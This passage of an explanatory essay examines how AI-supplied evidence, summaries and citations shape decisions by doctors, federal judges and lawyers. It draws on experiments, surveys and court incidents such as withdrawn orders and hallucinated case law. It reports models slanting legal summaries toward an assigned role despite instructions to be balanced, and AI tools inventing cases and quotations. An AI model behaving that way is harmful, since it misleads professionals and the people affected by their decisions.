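A doctor who distrusts an AI's conclusions but trusts its sources can therefore still reach the conclusion the AI would have given. Suppose a doctor asks only for evidence on two treatments for severe eczema, and the AI returns five passages, four of which favour treatment A. The doctor reads them carefully and chooses A. The reasoning is the doctor's own, but a different and equally reasonable search might have favoured B. Being sceptical of AI recommendations doesn't help here, because the AI only supplied the passages.

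The same concern has come up in the courts. After the UK government announced AI legal assistants for Crown Court judges, Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* quoted Dr Suttle on models that do "research and case analysis". He said such a model may not be making decisions, but "it is shaping the decisions that human decision ...".

The physicians in the CORA experiment always saw an answer next to the sources, so it didn't test what happens when an AI supplies only the evidence. Experiments on AI summaries come closer to testing this, although most of their participants were members of the public.

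Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Both kinds of summary shifted readers' attitudes towards the side they stressed, by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with no summary. Only the summaries stressing harms had a clear effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

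Summaries stressing benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people who were less familiar with the issue, but familiarity made no clear difference to the effect of summaries stressing harms. Doctors might therefore resist some kinds of slanted summary better than the public does, but probably not all kinds.

AI can slant a summary without being asked to. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) tested language models that summarised legal texts in an assigned role. The models selected facts that suited the role, even when they were told to be balanced. The paper raises the concern that models could do the same after inferring a user's role from earlier conversations. A specialist and a GP might then get different accounts of the same evidence without knowing it.

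Reading order also matters. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged four products sold on Amazon. They read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, then the other, and gave their opinion at each stage. The AI summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position.

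When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, so reading the original material could undo a first impression. But they often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. If doctors are similar, those who say they use AI "only for research" will understate its influence on their decisions. However, choosing a dog leash for a friend is very different from choosing a treatment, and doctors have far more knowledge with which to judge a summary.

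### What a summary leaves out

Omissions are a practical problem in hospitals. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected written comments from 10 physicians on 147 AI summaries of patients' notes. Of these comments, 46 were about missing information and only 5 were about hallucinated or otherwise incorrect information. One summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it summarised.

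The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could process only a limited amount of text, so a current system would probably omit less. But the figures leave out any gaps the physicians didn't notice. Kahl and colleagues cite a separate evaluation of summaries of 450 clinical notes, which found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%.

They suspect that some omissions arose because the tool used the same instructions for emergency and primary care doctors, who look for different things in a record. A bigger model can't fully solve that problem, because the right summary depends on the decision the doctor has to make. Without information about that decision, a system may not select the facts that matter.

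Readers can't rely on a summary's style to tell whether AI wrote it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked people with a background in machine learning to guess who had written the abstracts of research papers. Of 33 abstracts written entirely by a small AI model, readers correctly identified 3 and thought 20 were written entirely by humans. Some took a lack of results as a sign of AI, but human-written abstracts can also lack results.

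Specialists' summaries may still have qualities that other clinicians recognise. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), clinicians preferred specialists' summaries of the literature to AI ones by a wide margin, though they could not reliably tell which were which. Prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain this if they didn't know who had written each summary. Perhaps the specialists were better at choosing what to include.

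### Citations that few people open

Citations can also make an answer more convincing even when nobody reads them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others got pages the researchers had picked at random from those found for other people's questions.

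Citations raised trust even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. One citation raised trust as much as five. Participants hovered over citations to check the web address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations, with average ratings of 7.55 and 7.73. It seems that seeing the address was enough to remove the added trust, though participants who checked may have been more suspicious to begin with.

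Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found much the same in an experiment with 4,927 US adults. Reference links made people trust AI search results more, and the increase was no smaller when the links were broken or invented. The effect was larger among people with less education, so doctors may be less affected. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which AI answers users preferred. Preference rose with the number of citations, almost as strongly for irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) as for supporting ones (0.29).

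A long list of references is not a good sign that an AI system is reliable. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often chatbots cited sources did not correspond to their accuracy.

The dermatologists had to rate every passage before giving a final answer, which guarded against this kind of inattention. Even so, they abandoned 15 right answers for wrong advice that they thought a source supported. A busy doctor who only notices that an answer has references would be less likely to discover that they don't support it. The doctor would also see the name of the guideline or journal, which the experiment hid and which could make a weak passage more persuasive.

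### How sources help people catch errors

Sources may help because they give an expert something to check, whereas an answer without them can only be taken on trust or ignored. The dermatology data partly support this explanation. When physicians found no support for a wrong answer, they resisted it in 23 of 25 cases. Their ratings also tracked CORA's accuracy, which was 92.9% on questions where most raters found at least one supporting source and 65.8% where they found none.

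*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that sources themselves make the difference, because the experiment controlled what participants saw. It gave 308 laypeople difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with clickable sources, a written explanation, both or neither. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

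| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.8% | 67.2% |
| Sources only | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources and explanation | 23.1% | 79.9% |

Sources alone improved accuracy both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it when the AI was wrong, and adding them to the sources cancelled most of the protection against wrong answers. Providing both could still be better if the AI is accurate. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did here, they would score about 74% with sources and explanations and 69% with sources only, but they would miss more of the AI's errors when given explanations.

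Even with sources alone, people answered correctly less than a third of the time when the AI was wrong. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they ignored the sources provided. Kim and colleagues stress that their sources were real and mostly accurate and relevant, so their experiment shows what good sources can do. CORA's wrong answers, by contrast, came with passages that could not have established those answers.

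The effect of a citation also depends on what it links to. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened the steps and results of the data analysis behind a chatbot's claim. With these citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than with no explanation. Readers can spot a mistake in a number when they can see how it was calculated, but a passage on the right topic may not be enough for a doctor to spot one.

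*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking the same AI output. It asked 162 laypeople to judge facts that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 70% of the facts were right. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third saw an explanation from another AI.

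People accepted 71.5% of the answers with the full article, 64.7% with the paragraphs and 86.5% with the AI explanation. The explanations made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. The group that saw them missed many more of the errors and reported more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

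When the fact was simple, the paragraphs cut the time per correct judgment to 33 seconds, compared with 46 for the full article, with no clear loss of accuracy. For answers that combined several points, such as a study's main finding, accuracy was highest with the full article, although its lead over the paragraphs could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues suggest that short extracts can leave out what a checker needs. Most clinical questions also need answers that combine several points, so a doctor who wants to be sure of the answer may have to read well beyond the passages the AI selected.

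## Federal judges: research but not decisions

US federal judges seem to separate research from deciding even more sharply than doctors do. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. The table shows how the 110 judges who answered the question about specific tasks said they used AI. They could choose more than one task.

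| Use of AI in judicial work | Share | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | 17 |
| Drafting letters, emails and articles | 7.3% | 8 |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other case documents | 1.8% | 2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | 2 |
| "I don't use AI in my work" | 50.9% | 56 |

More than six times as many judges used AI for research as used it to inform decisions. In the American Medical Association's survey of doctors, which used different questions, little more than twice as many used AI for research summaries as for assistive diagnosis. Nobody asked the two judges who make decisions with AI what kind of decisions they meant.

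Many judges described the same boundary in their comments. One said that law clerks, who research and draft for a judge, may use AI for research, but "we specifically do not allow AI to reason or write for us". Another, who was very concerned about AI, could imagine using it to "propose alternate legal conclusions after Chambers has arrived at an answer". The trainee GPs in Germany similarly formed their own view before asking the model.

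Clerks may use AI more than judges do. Of the judges surveyed, 39.8% said others in their chambers used it for legal research, and some wrote that they didn't know what their staff did. A fifth of the judges formally prohibited AI in chambers, a third permitted it, and about a quarter had no official policy.

### Who answered, and what they counted as AI

Response rates ranged from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeals judges, only six of whom replied. The margin of error, about nine percentage points either way when judges split evenly, covers only random sampling error and doesn't account for the 390 judges who never answered. If they used AI for research half as often as those who answered, the share among all 502 would be about 18%, not 30%. The true share could also be higher than 30%, because judges who use AI may have preferred not to say so.

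The judges had reason to be discreet about using AI. Six weeks earlier, two federal judges had admitted that their staff had used AI in preparing faulty orders, and one respondent gave such incidents as a reason for not exploring AI further. The ranking of uses is probably more reliable than the percentages, but embarrassment could affect it too, because admitting to AI-assisted research is much easier than admitting that AI helped decide a case.

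The judges' answers about whether they use AI are inconsistent. Given a list of 12 tools, 43 judges (38.4%) said they never used any of them at work. Soon afterwards, 56 judges (50.9%) ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 who had reported using a listed tool, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges overlooked something or used AI too rarely to count it. Some may also not think of a feature built into a legal database as AI.

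The judges used such features most. Among them, 38.4% used the AI research tools in Westlaw, a long-established legal database, at least occasionally, while 28.6% used ChatGPT that often. The gap was proportionally wider for weekly use, with 13.4% using Westlaw's tools at least weekly and 4.5% using ChatGPT. One judge who did not yet have permission to use the AI in Westlaw or its competitor Lexis wanted it because "I can trust them to find real cases". Access also matters, since several judges said their courts had approved few or no AI tools.

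A tool that searches a database of real cases is less likely to invent one, but Jaitley and colleagues point out that other errors, such as misstating what a case decided, are harder to prevent. Judges described both kinds of failure. One clerk wrote a legal memo and then asked an AI tool for its own version, which cited 11 cases, 10 of them fake. One judge had heard from a colleague about an AI summary of a transcript that included a witness who never testified.

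### Two orders withdrawn after AI research

In the summer of 2025, AI errors reached court orders through research and summarising, uses that many judges regard as safe. On June 30, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion that let investors continue suing the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers then wrote to the court about a series of errors. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, listed them in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, included quotations that did not appear in the cited cases, and misstated how other cases had ended.

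Neals (2025) explained to the courts' administrators that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. The judge's policy already banned generative AI for both research and drafting, but staff had heard of it only by word of mouth.

On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to MeriTalk, the order misquoted the law, named parties who were not in the case and referred to declarations by four people who had no connection to it. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the case file.

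Both judges said that an early draft had gone onto the public record before the usual reviews, which include checking citations. Wingate called the cause "a lapse in human oversight". Under the checking rule set out earlier, these quick checks were worth making. In both cases, the parties caught the errors. One surveyed judge, who has thousands of open cases, also relies on opposing lawyers to spot fake citations in briefs. That safeguard is much weaker when the other side has no lawyer.

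Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reported that Wingate distinguished these mistakes from errors in "core legal reasoning", and that Neals's corrected opinion again refused to dismiss the CorMedix lawsuit. So the faulty research doesn't seem to have changed the result in that case. This is only partly reassuring, because a court's authorities should help determine its conclusion. If the conclusion stays the same after some of them turn out not to say what the court claimed, readers may wonder how much they mattered.

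Judges had already sanctioned dozens of lawyers for citing invented cases, according to Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor. After the two withdrawals, Neals put the ban on AI in writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and requires staff to attach printed copies of the cases it cites. European Union lawmakers had been less inclined to see research as safe. Their AI Act classes AI that helps courts research facts and law as high-risk.

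### AI as the judge in a war crimes appeal

Whether judges are right not to let AI decide cases depends partly on how it would decide them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 federal judges and a group of law students. In the case, which came from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a general had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The appeal depended on whether prosecutors had to prove that the general "specifically directed" this help towards the crimes.

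Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received an earlier ruling that such proof was unnecessary, which favored upholding the conviction. The other half received one that required such proof, which favored overturning the conviction. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal, a difference that had no bearing on the legal question. In two of the four combinations, precedent and sympathy favored opposite outcomes.

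On average, the judges gave little weight to the precedent and ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant. The students were more likely to follow the precedent and less swayed by sympathy, and GPT-4o behaved like the students. Posner and Saran tried prompts designed to make the model act more like the judges, but the prompts didn't work.

GPT-4o's decisions changed with the precedent. Its training data may have included the real case, but recalling the real outcome can't explain the change, because it would have produced the same answer in every version. The evidence about the judges is weaker because there were only 31 of them across four versions, or about eight per version.

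### A car accident and two states' laws

Critics of the first experiment objected that a war crimes appeal is far from a judge's normal work. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) therefore repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges, using a more ordinary case. A passenger is severely injured in a car that a friend is driving, and the court sets the damages for pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge must decide only which state's law applies.

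Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, a looser test that selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann designed the case so that this would be the state where both friends live.

| Court | Accident | Both live in | Correct law | Damages |
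|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | $250,000 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | $250,000 |

Each of the four cases came in two versions, one with a more sympathetic passenger and one with a more sympathetic driver. For example, a party might be a paramedic in one version and a drug dealer in another. The judges had 50 minutes, arguments from both sides, and the full text of every case and statute the parties cited.

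The judges chose the correct law 52% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. With only 61 judges, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 40% and 65%. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were right every time. Only some older models, which don't reason step by step before answering, did worse than the judges, and then only slightly. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party.

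"Correct" here means what the experiment's designers thought the law required. Posner and Saran point out that a standard gives judges discretion, so a South Dakota judge who looked beyond the friends' home state may have been using that discretion rather than making a mistake. This defence is much weaker in the Wyoming cases, where the rule specifies the place of the accident.

### Questions without a single right answer

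The accident case suits a model well because the facts are settled and the materials contain the test. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied cases in which following a legal rule conflicts with doing justice in the circumstances. They compared three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. They ran six experiments using short written cases, with about 50,000 decisions in total.

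People balanced the rule against fairness, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking them to give reasons made little difference. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than people.

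If a court used such a model, whoever wrote its instructions would do most of the balancing between law and fairness, before anyone knew the facts of the case. All three models are now well behind the best available. Newer models may balance the two better, but the accident experiment can't show this because its scoring rewarded only applying the formal law.

The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. Consistency is usually good in a court, where similar cases should have similar outcomes. But if a model is consistently wrong, every court using it would repeat the mistake, whereas human judges are more likely to make different ones.

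Different models can also consistently give opposite answers. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract to take a better offer if they could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%, so the choice of model would largely determine the answer. Neither figure is an error rate, because law professors have long argued about this question.

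*Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that models interpreting legal language could reach very different conclusions when researchers changed the question's format. The models' answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

Asking AI how people ordinarily use a word resembles looking it up in a dictionary. In an insurance case, the appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked AI models whether "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline, though the answer did not decide the appeal. Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that inferring ordinary meaning still requires discretionary choices. A judge chooses which model to use, how to phrase the question and how much weight to give the answer, and each choice can affect the result.

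### Mistakes or good judgment

These experiments could mean that judges make mistakes that AI could correct, or that departing from a rule is sometimes part of a judge's job. Scholars call strict rule-following "formalism". Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and the circumstances of a case, and some think the law develops and keeps public acceptance partly for that reason. On this view, an AI judge that always followed the formal law would endanger the rule of law.

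The accident results favour the first reading. If the judges had departed from the law to help deserving people, sympathy for the parties should have predicted their decisions, but it did not. They may have had another aim that the experiment didn't measure, but confusion about an unfamiliar question seems at least as likely. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner said the judges occasionally made factual or legal errors, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

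In the war crimes case, sympathy did predict the judges' decisions, but that doesn't mean they decided wisely. Remorse may be a good reason for a lighter sentence, but the judges were deciding whether a conviction should stand. Two defendants who had done the same things would have had different chances of going free because one behaved better afterwards.

Posner pointed out how closely GPT-4o resembled the students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" An earlier version of *Judge AI*, which Norton and Rapoport quote, went further and treated the resemblance as a sign that GPT-4o was the worse judge. It also argued that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. But students aren't ready to be judges for many reasons, including inexperience with witnesses and trials, and none of these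 prevents them from applying a precedent correctly.

Norton describes judging as more formalist than the experiments suggest. If the law requires a bad result, Norton said, "I will hold my nose and do it." This may describe how judges think they should decide more accurately than how they actually decide. Norton also described ways to object without disobeying, such as adding a footnote, urging the appeals court to reconsider, or warning lawyers early that they might prefer to settle. An experiment that records only which side won would not capture these.

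Human judges have the strongest case for departing from a rule where the law itself asks for balancing. Bankruptcy judges, for example, have some limited power to do what is fair in the circumstances. In such cases, the rigidity that Katz and Zamir found would be a defect even by the law's own standard. Where a clear rule applies and nobody has a good reason to depart from it, the human judges' inconsistency is hard to defend.

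### Why an accurate model might still not be a judge

Better models could remove accuracy as a reason for keeping decisions human, and may already have done so on questions like the accident case. Another reason is legitimacy, which doesn't depend on error rates. A court can take away people's money or freedom without their agreement, so it arguably owes them a decision by a person who has considered their case and answers for the result.

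In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) separates the two reasons. Avery classes accuracy, transparency and accountability as "easy" problems, meaning we can at least imagine solving them. The "hard" problem is whether AI's output should count as law in the full sense even if AI reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that AI judges would be undesirable even if they accurately predicted what a good judge would decide. The prediction would come from correlations in the wording of legal texts, so the litigant would get the right answer without anyone judging the case.

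Another argument, made in *What is it like to be a Judge*, is that a human judge remains the same accountable person over time, whereas a developer may retrain or replace a model before an appeal. But human judges also retire, fall ill and die. Klerman and Spamann asked participants in their experiment to take over from a judge who had stepped down because of ill health. Courts cope because the record, the written reasons and the institution remain. A court could in principle also keep an old version of a model.

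Accountability is harder to replace. When the orders in New Jersey and Mississippi turned out to be faulty, two named judges had to explain them to a senator, although an intern and a clerk had used the AI. One judge in the survey would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with hallucinated citations. An AI system has no position or reputation to lose in this way. Posner also doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. The same doubt applies to judges if, as realists believe, their opinions leave out some of their real motives, but people can at least question and criticise a judge.

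When the arguments are evenly balanced, Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". This is a reason to keep human judges even when they are no more accurate than chance.

Under the legitimacy argument, a human signature is also not enough. A judge who adopts an AI's ruling without working through the case is accountable for it, but the litigant has still not had a person's decision. Public confidence also matters. In February 2026 a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper about using AI in some aspects of a case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that the court quoted Grassley's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not get the impression that judges are outsourcing that judgment.

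Requiring a human decision leads to more errors if the human is less accurate than the AI. In the accident case, wrongly applying Kansas law would deprive the injured passenger of $500,000 in damages, and knowing that a person made the mistake may not be much comfort. People might reasonably accept that risk in a criminal trial but not in a routine commercial dispute. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, has already developed an AI-driven platform, and Posner suggests that AI may spread in private disputes before it does in courts. The legitimacy objection is much weaker when two companies agree in advance to let an AI system settle their disputes, because they have consented to the process, which courts don't ask defendants to do.

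## Lawyers: invented and misread authorities

Lawyers, like judges, hand research to AI more readily than decisions. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* reports on a survey of more than 250 legal professionals by the recruitment firm Paragon Legal. Legal research and case summaries were among the tasks respondents automated most, but 45% said final contract approval was off-limits for AI, 42% said the same of ethics and compliance judgments, and 37% would not trust it with litigation decisions. Each of these groups is a minority, so many lawyers set different limits or none.

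Only one in five respondents placed high trust in AI-generated legal work, and 67% had needed to override or correct it. The corrections show that many lawyers check, but not how many errors they miss.

Worry about errors has grown along with use. In mid-2026 LexisNexis surveyed 543 UK legal professionals for *Scaling up* and found that 94% had adopted generative AI. The share concerned about inaccurate or invented output had risen from 57% at the start of 2024 to 83%. The survey also found that 81% felt more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources, a result that favors LexisNexis because it sells such tools. Still, the answers suggest that by 2026 few lawyers were unaware that AI invents things.

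### From one airline case to more than 2,000

The first well-known case of AI-invented law was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York in 2023. Two lawyers were trying to stop a court dismissing their client's injury claim against an airline. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged them, they stood by the cases and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also generated.

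Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them for the original mistake, for failing to check, and for persisting after others had questioned the opinions.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A few involve judges, such as those who withdrew the faulty orders in New Jersey and Mississippi.

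Large, well-staffed firms make these errors too. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* recounts that in April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in the US, apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge for a filing with invented citations.

### An invented precedent in a child's prosecution

In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue a case against a boy accused of a serious sexual offence at the age of 11. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reported in November that her written record referred three times to a 2024 ruling called *R v J*, which does not exist.

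A chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers received the record only in October, and then discovered that there was no such case. The prosecutor explained that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The lawyers replied that the legal points she had drawn from it weren't in that case, which would mean that she had first cited an invented authority and then misread a real one.

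The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but refused to stop the prosecution. Several of the legal principles in her record were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the others. The law in the record was therefore sound enough to support the decision, even though the source cited for it did not exist.

The judgment doesn't mention AI. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports the Guardian's understanding that the nonexistent case came from an AI summary produced by an ordinary internet search. The CPS said only that the error arose from "conducting legal research using the internet". It told the newspaper that its policy does not allow AI to make legal decisions and requires human checks for accuracy.

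If the Guardian's account is right, the prosecutor may not have thought she was using AI. People have long used search engines to find sources, and the AI summary appears on the same page as the links. The policy also protected the wrong stage of the work. A person made the decision, but some of the reasons she gave depended on faulty retrieval.

The CPS had already admitted a similar failure in an extradition case. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the CPS cited two non-existent authorities in its grounds for opposing an appeal, and a junior barrister repeated them in later submissions. Nobody noticed the error when the court considered whether to allow the appeal to proceed. The junior barrister questioned the authorities shortly before the other side did.

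### Three kinds of error and the checks that catch them

An invented case is the easiest error to catch, because a lawyer only has to look it up. CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, shows whether a citation leads to a real case. Since 2024, it has also let software developers check every citation in a brief at once against the more than 18 million citations in its records.

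Lawyers should check the case name as well as the citation number, since an AI can attach an invented name to the citation of a real but unrelated case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation. Both databases also added the full text of a fake decision from *Mata*, because Judge Castel had attached it to his opinion as a warning. They removed it within a few days.

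A false quotation from a real case is harder to spot because looking up the case succeeds. A federal appeals court dealt with one in 2026 in *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms*. To catch such a quotation, a lawyer has to open the decision and search for the quoted words, which takes perhaps another minute or two. The search shows whether the words are there, but not whether they come from a dissent or whether the next paragraph qualifies them.

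The hardest error to catch is a misread authority, where the case is real but does not support the point, because looking up the case only confirms that it exists. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* describes how Lexis+ AI called a legal rule good law and cited the case that had overruled it. A lawyer who only clicked the link would have found a real decision on the right topic. Doctors face the same problem when a medical AI cites a relevant guideline that doesn't settle the question.

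A citator, a service that flags decisions later courts have overturned, can catch some misread authorities. Full citators generally require a paid subscription, although Free Law Project is building a free one. Even with a citator, a lawyer can cite a case that is still good law but doesn't establish what the lawyer says it does. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether a source supports a claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the type of source and the stage of the proceedings. A dissent can't justify the same claim as a binding statute, even if the lawyer cites both accurately.

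At this point, checking what the AI found requires judgment. Competent lawyers may disagree about how far a precedent extends, and arguing about that is a large part of their job. People without legal training are the least able to do this check, since they may be able to confirm that a case exists but not what it decided.

Checking every citation still won't reveal what a brief leaves out. Hicks describes a test by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings when writing briefs. Catching these errors requires a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

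AI can do part of the checking, but someone then has to sort out its false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether five models could find them. GPT-5, working in steps with access to tools, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of errors found) and precision (the share of warnings that are correct), was 55.0%. If both figures cover the same warnings, its precision was about 41%, which means about six in ten warnings were false alarms.

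All five models had trouble with the subtler errors. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5 did worst on the errors that also take a human reader the most work to catch. A lawyer could sensibly use such a tool to find invented cases while still reading the important authorities in full.

### How legal research tools compare with lawyers

Publishers have tried to solve the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system retrieves documents from their legal databases and a language model writes an answer from them. Some companies advertised the results as free of hallucinations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

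That figure includes wrong answers and answers whose sources didn't support them, such as the overruled case above, so it does not mean that up to a third of the cited cases were fake. The tools tested are also now out of date. The study did not cover Protégé or CoCounsel, which LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters released in 2025.

A more recent test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), compared AI with lawyers directly. Several large US law firms helped write 200 research questions typical of private practice. Three legal AI products and ChatGPT answered them in July 2025. Lawyers from a US firm, who had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI, also answered them. Lawyers and law librarians then scored the answers without being told who or what had written them.

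Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) gives the scores for each criterion. An answer is accurate if it is correct, authoritative if it cites relevant and valid sources, and appropriate if a lawyer could send it to a client or colleague. The last column combines the three scores using Vals AI's weights of 50%, 40% and 10%.

| Who answered | Accuracy | Authoritativeness | Appropriateness | Weighted score |
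|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal AI products (average) | 80% | 76% | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | 80% | 70% | 67% | 75% |
| Lawyers without AI | 71% | 68% | 60% | 69% |

The AI products' average score was higher than the lawyers' on 150 of the questions, by an average of 31 percentage points. Where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of nine points. But the lawyers led on four of the ten question types, especially where an answer needed more context or had to combine several jurisdictions' laws. They also received fewer scores of zero.

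The lawyers may have scored lower partly because they tended to write short, direct answers, while the evaluators were looking for every element of a reference answer. Each question also specified which jurisdiction the AI products should search, which made the task easier for them than it would often be in practice.

The choice of products also limits the result. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were all absent. At least one participating company is also a Vals AI customer. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a later test in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel on 50 complex tasks, but Thomson Reuters was testing its own product.

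With those reservations, the Vals AI results make it look reasonable for lawyers to delegate research to AI. Unaided lawyers made many mistakes, and the AI products made fewer on average. But missing a useful precedent usually only weakens a brief, while citing an invented one may get a lawyer fined or suspended. The Vals AI scores don't separate these errors, so lawyers can't use them to estimate how often an AI product will invent a case.

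It is also unclear whether language models have become steadily less likely to invent citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models that found no consistent decline. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model, and one weak release doesn't establish the overall trend. But a lawyer can't assume that a newer model is less likely to invent citations just because it is better at other things.

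### What the count of court cases can show

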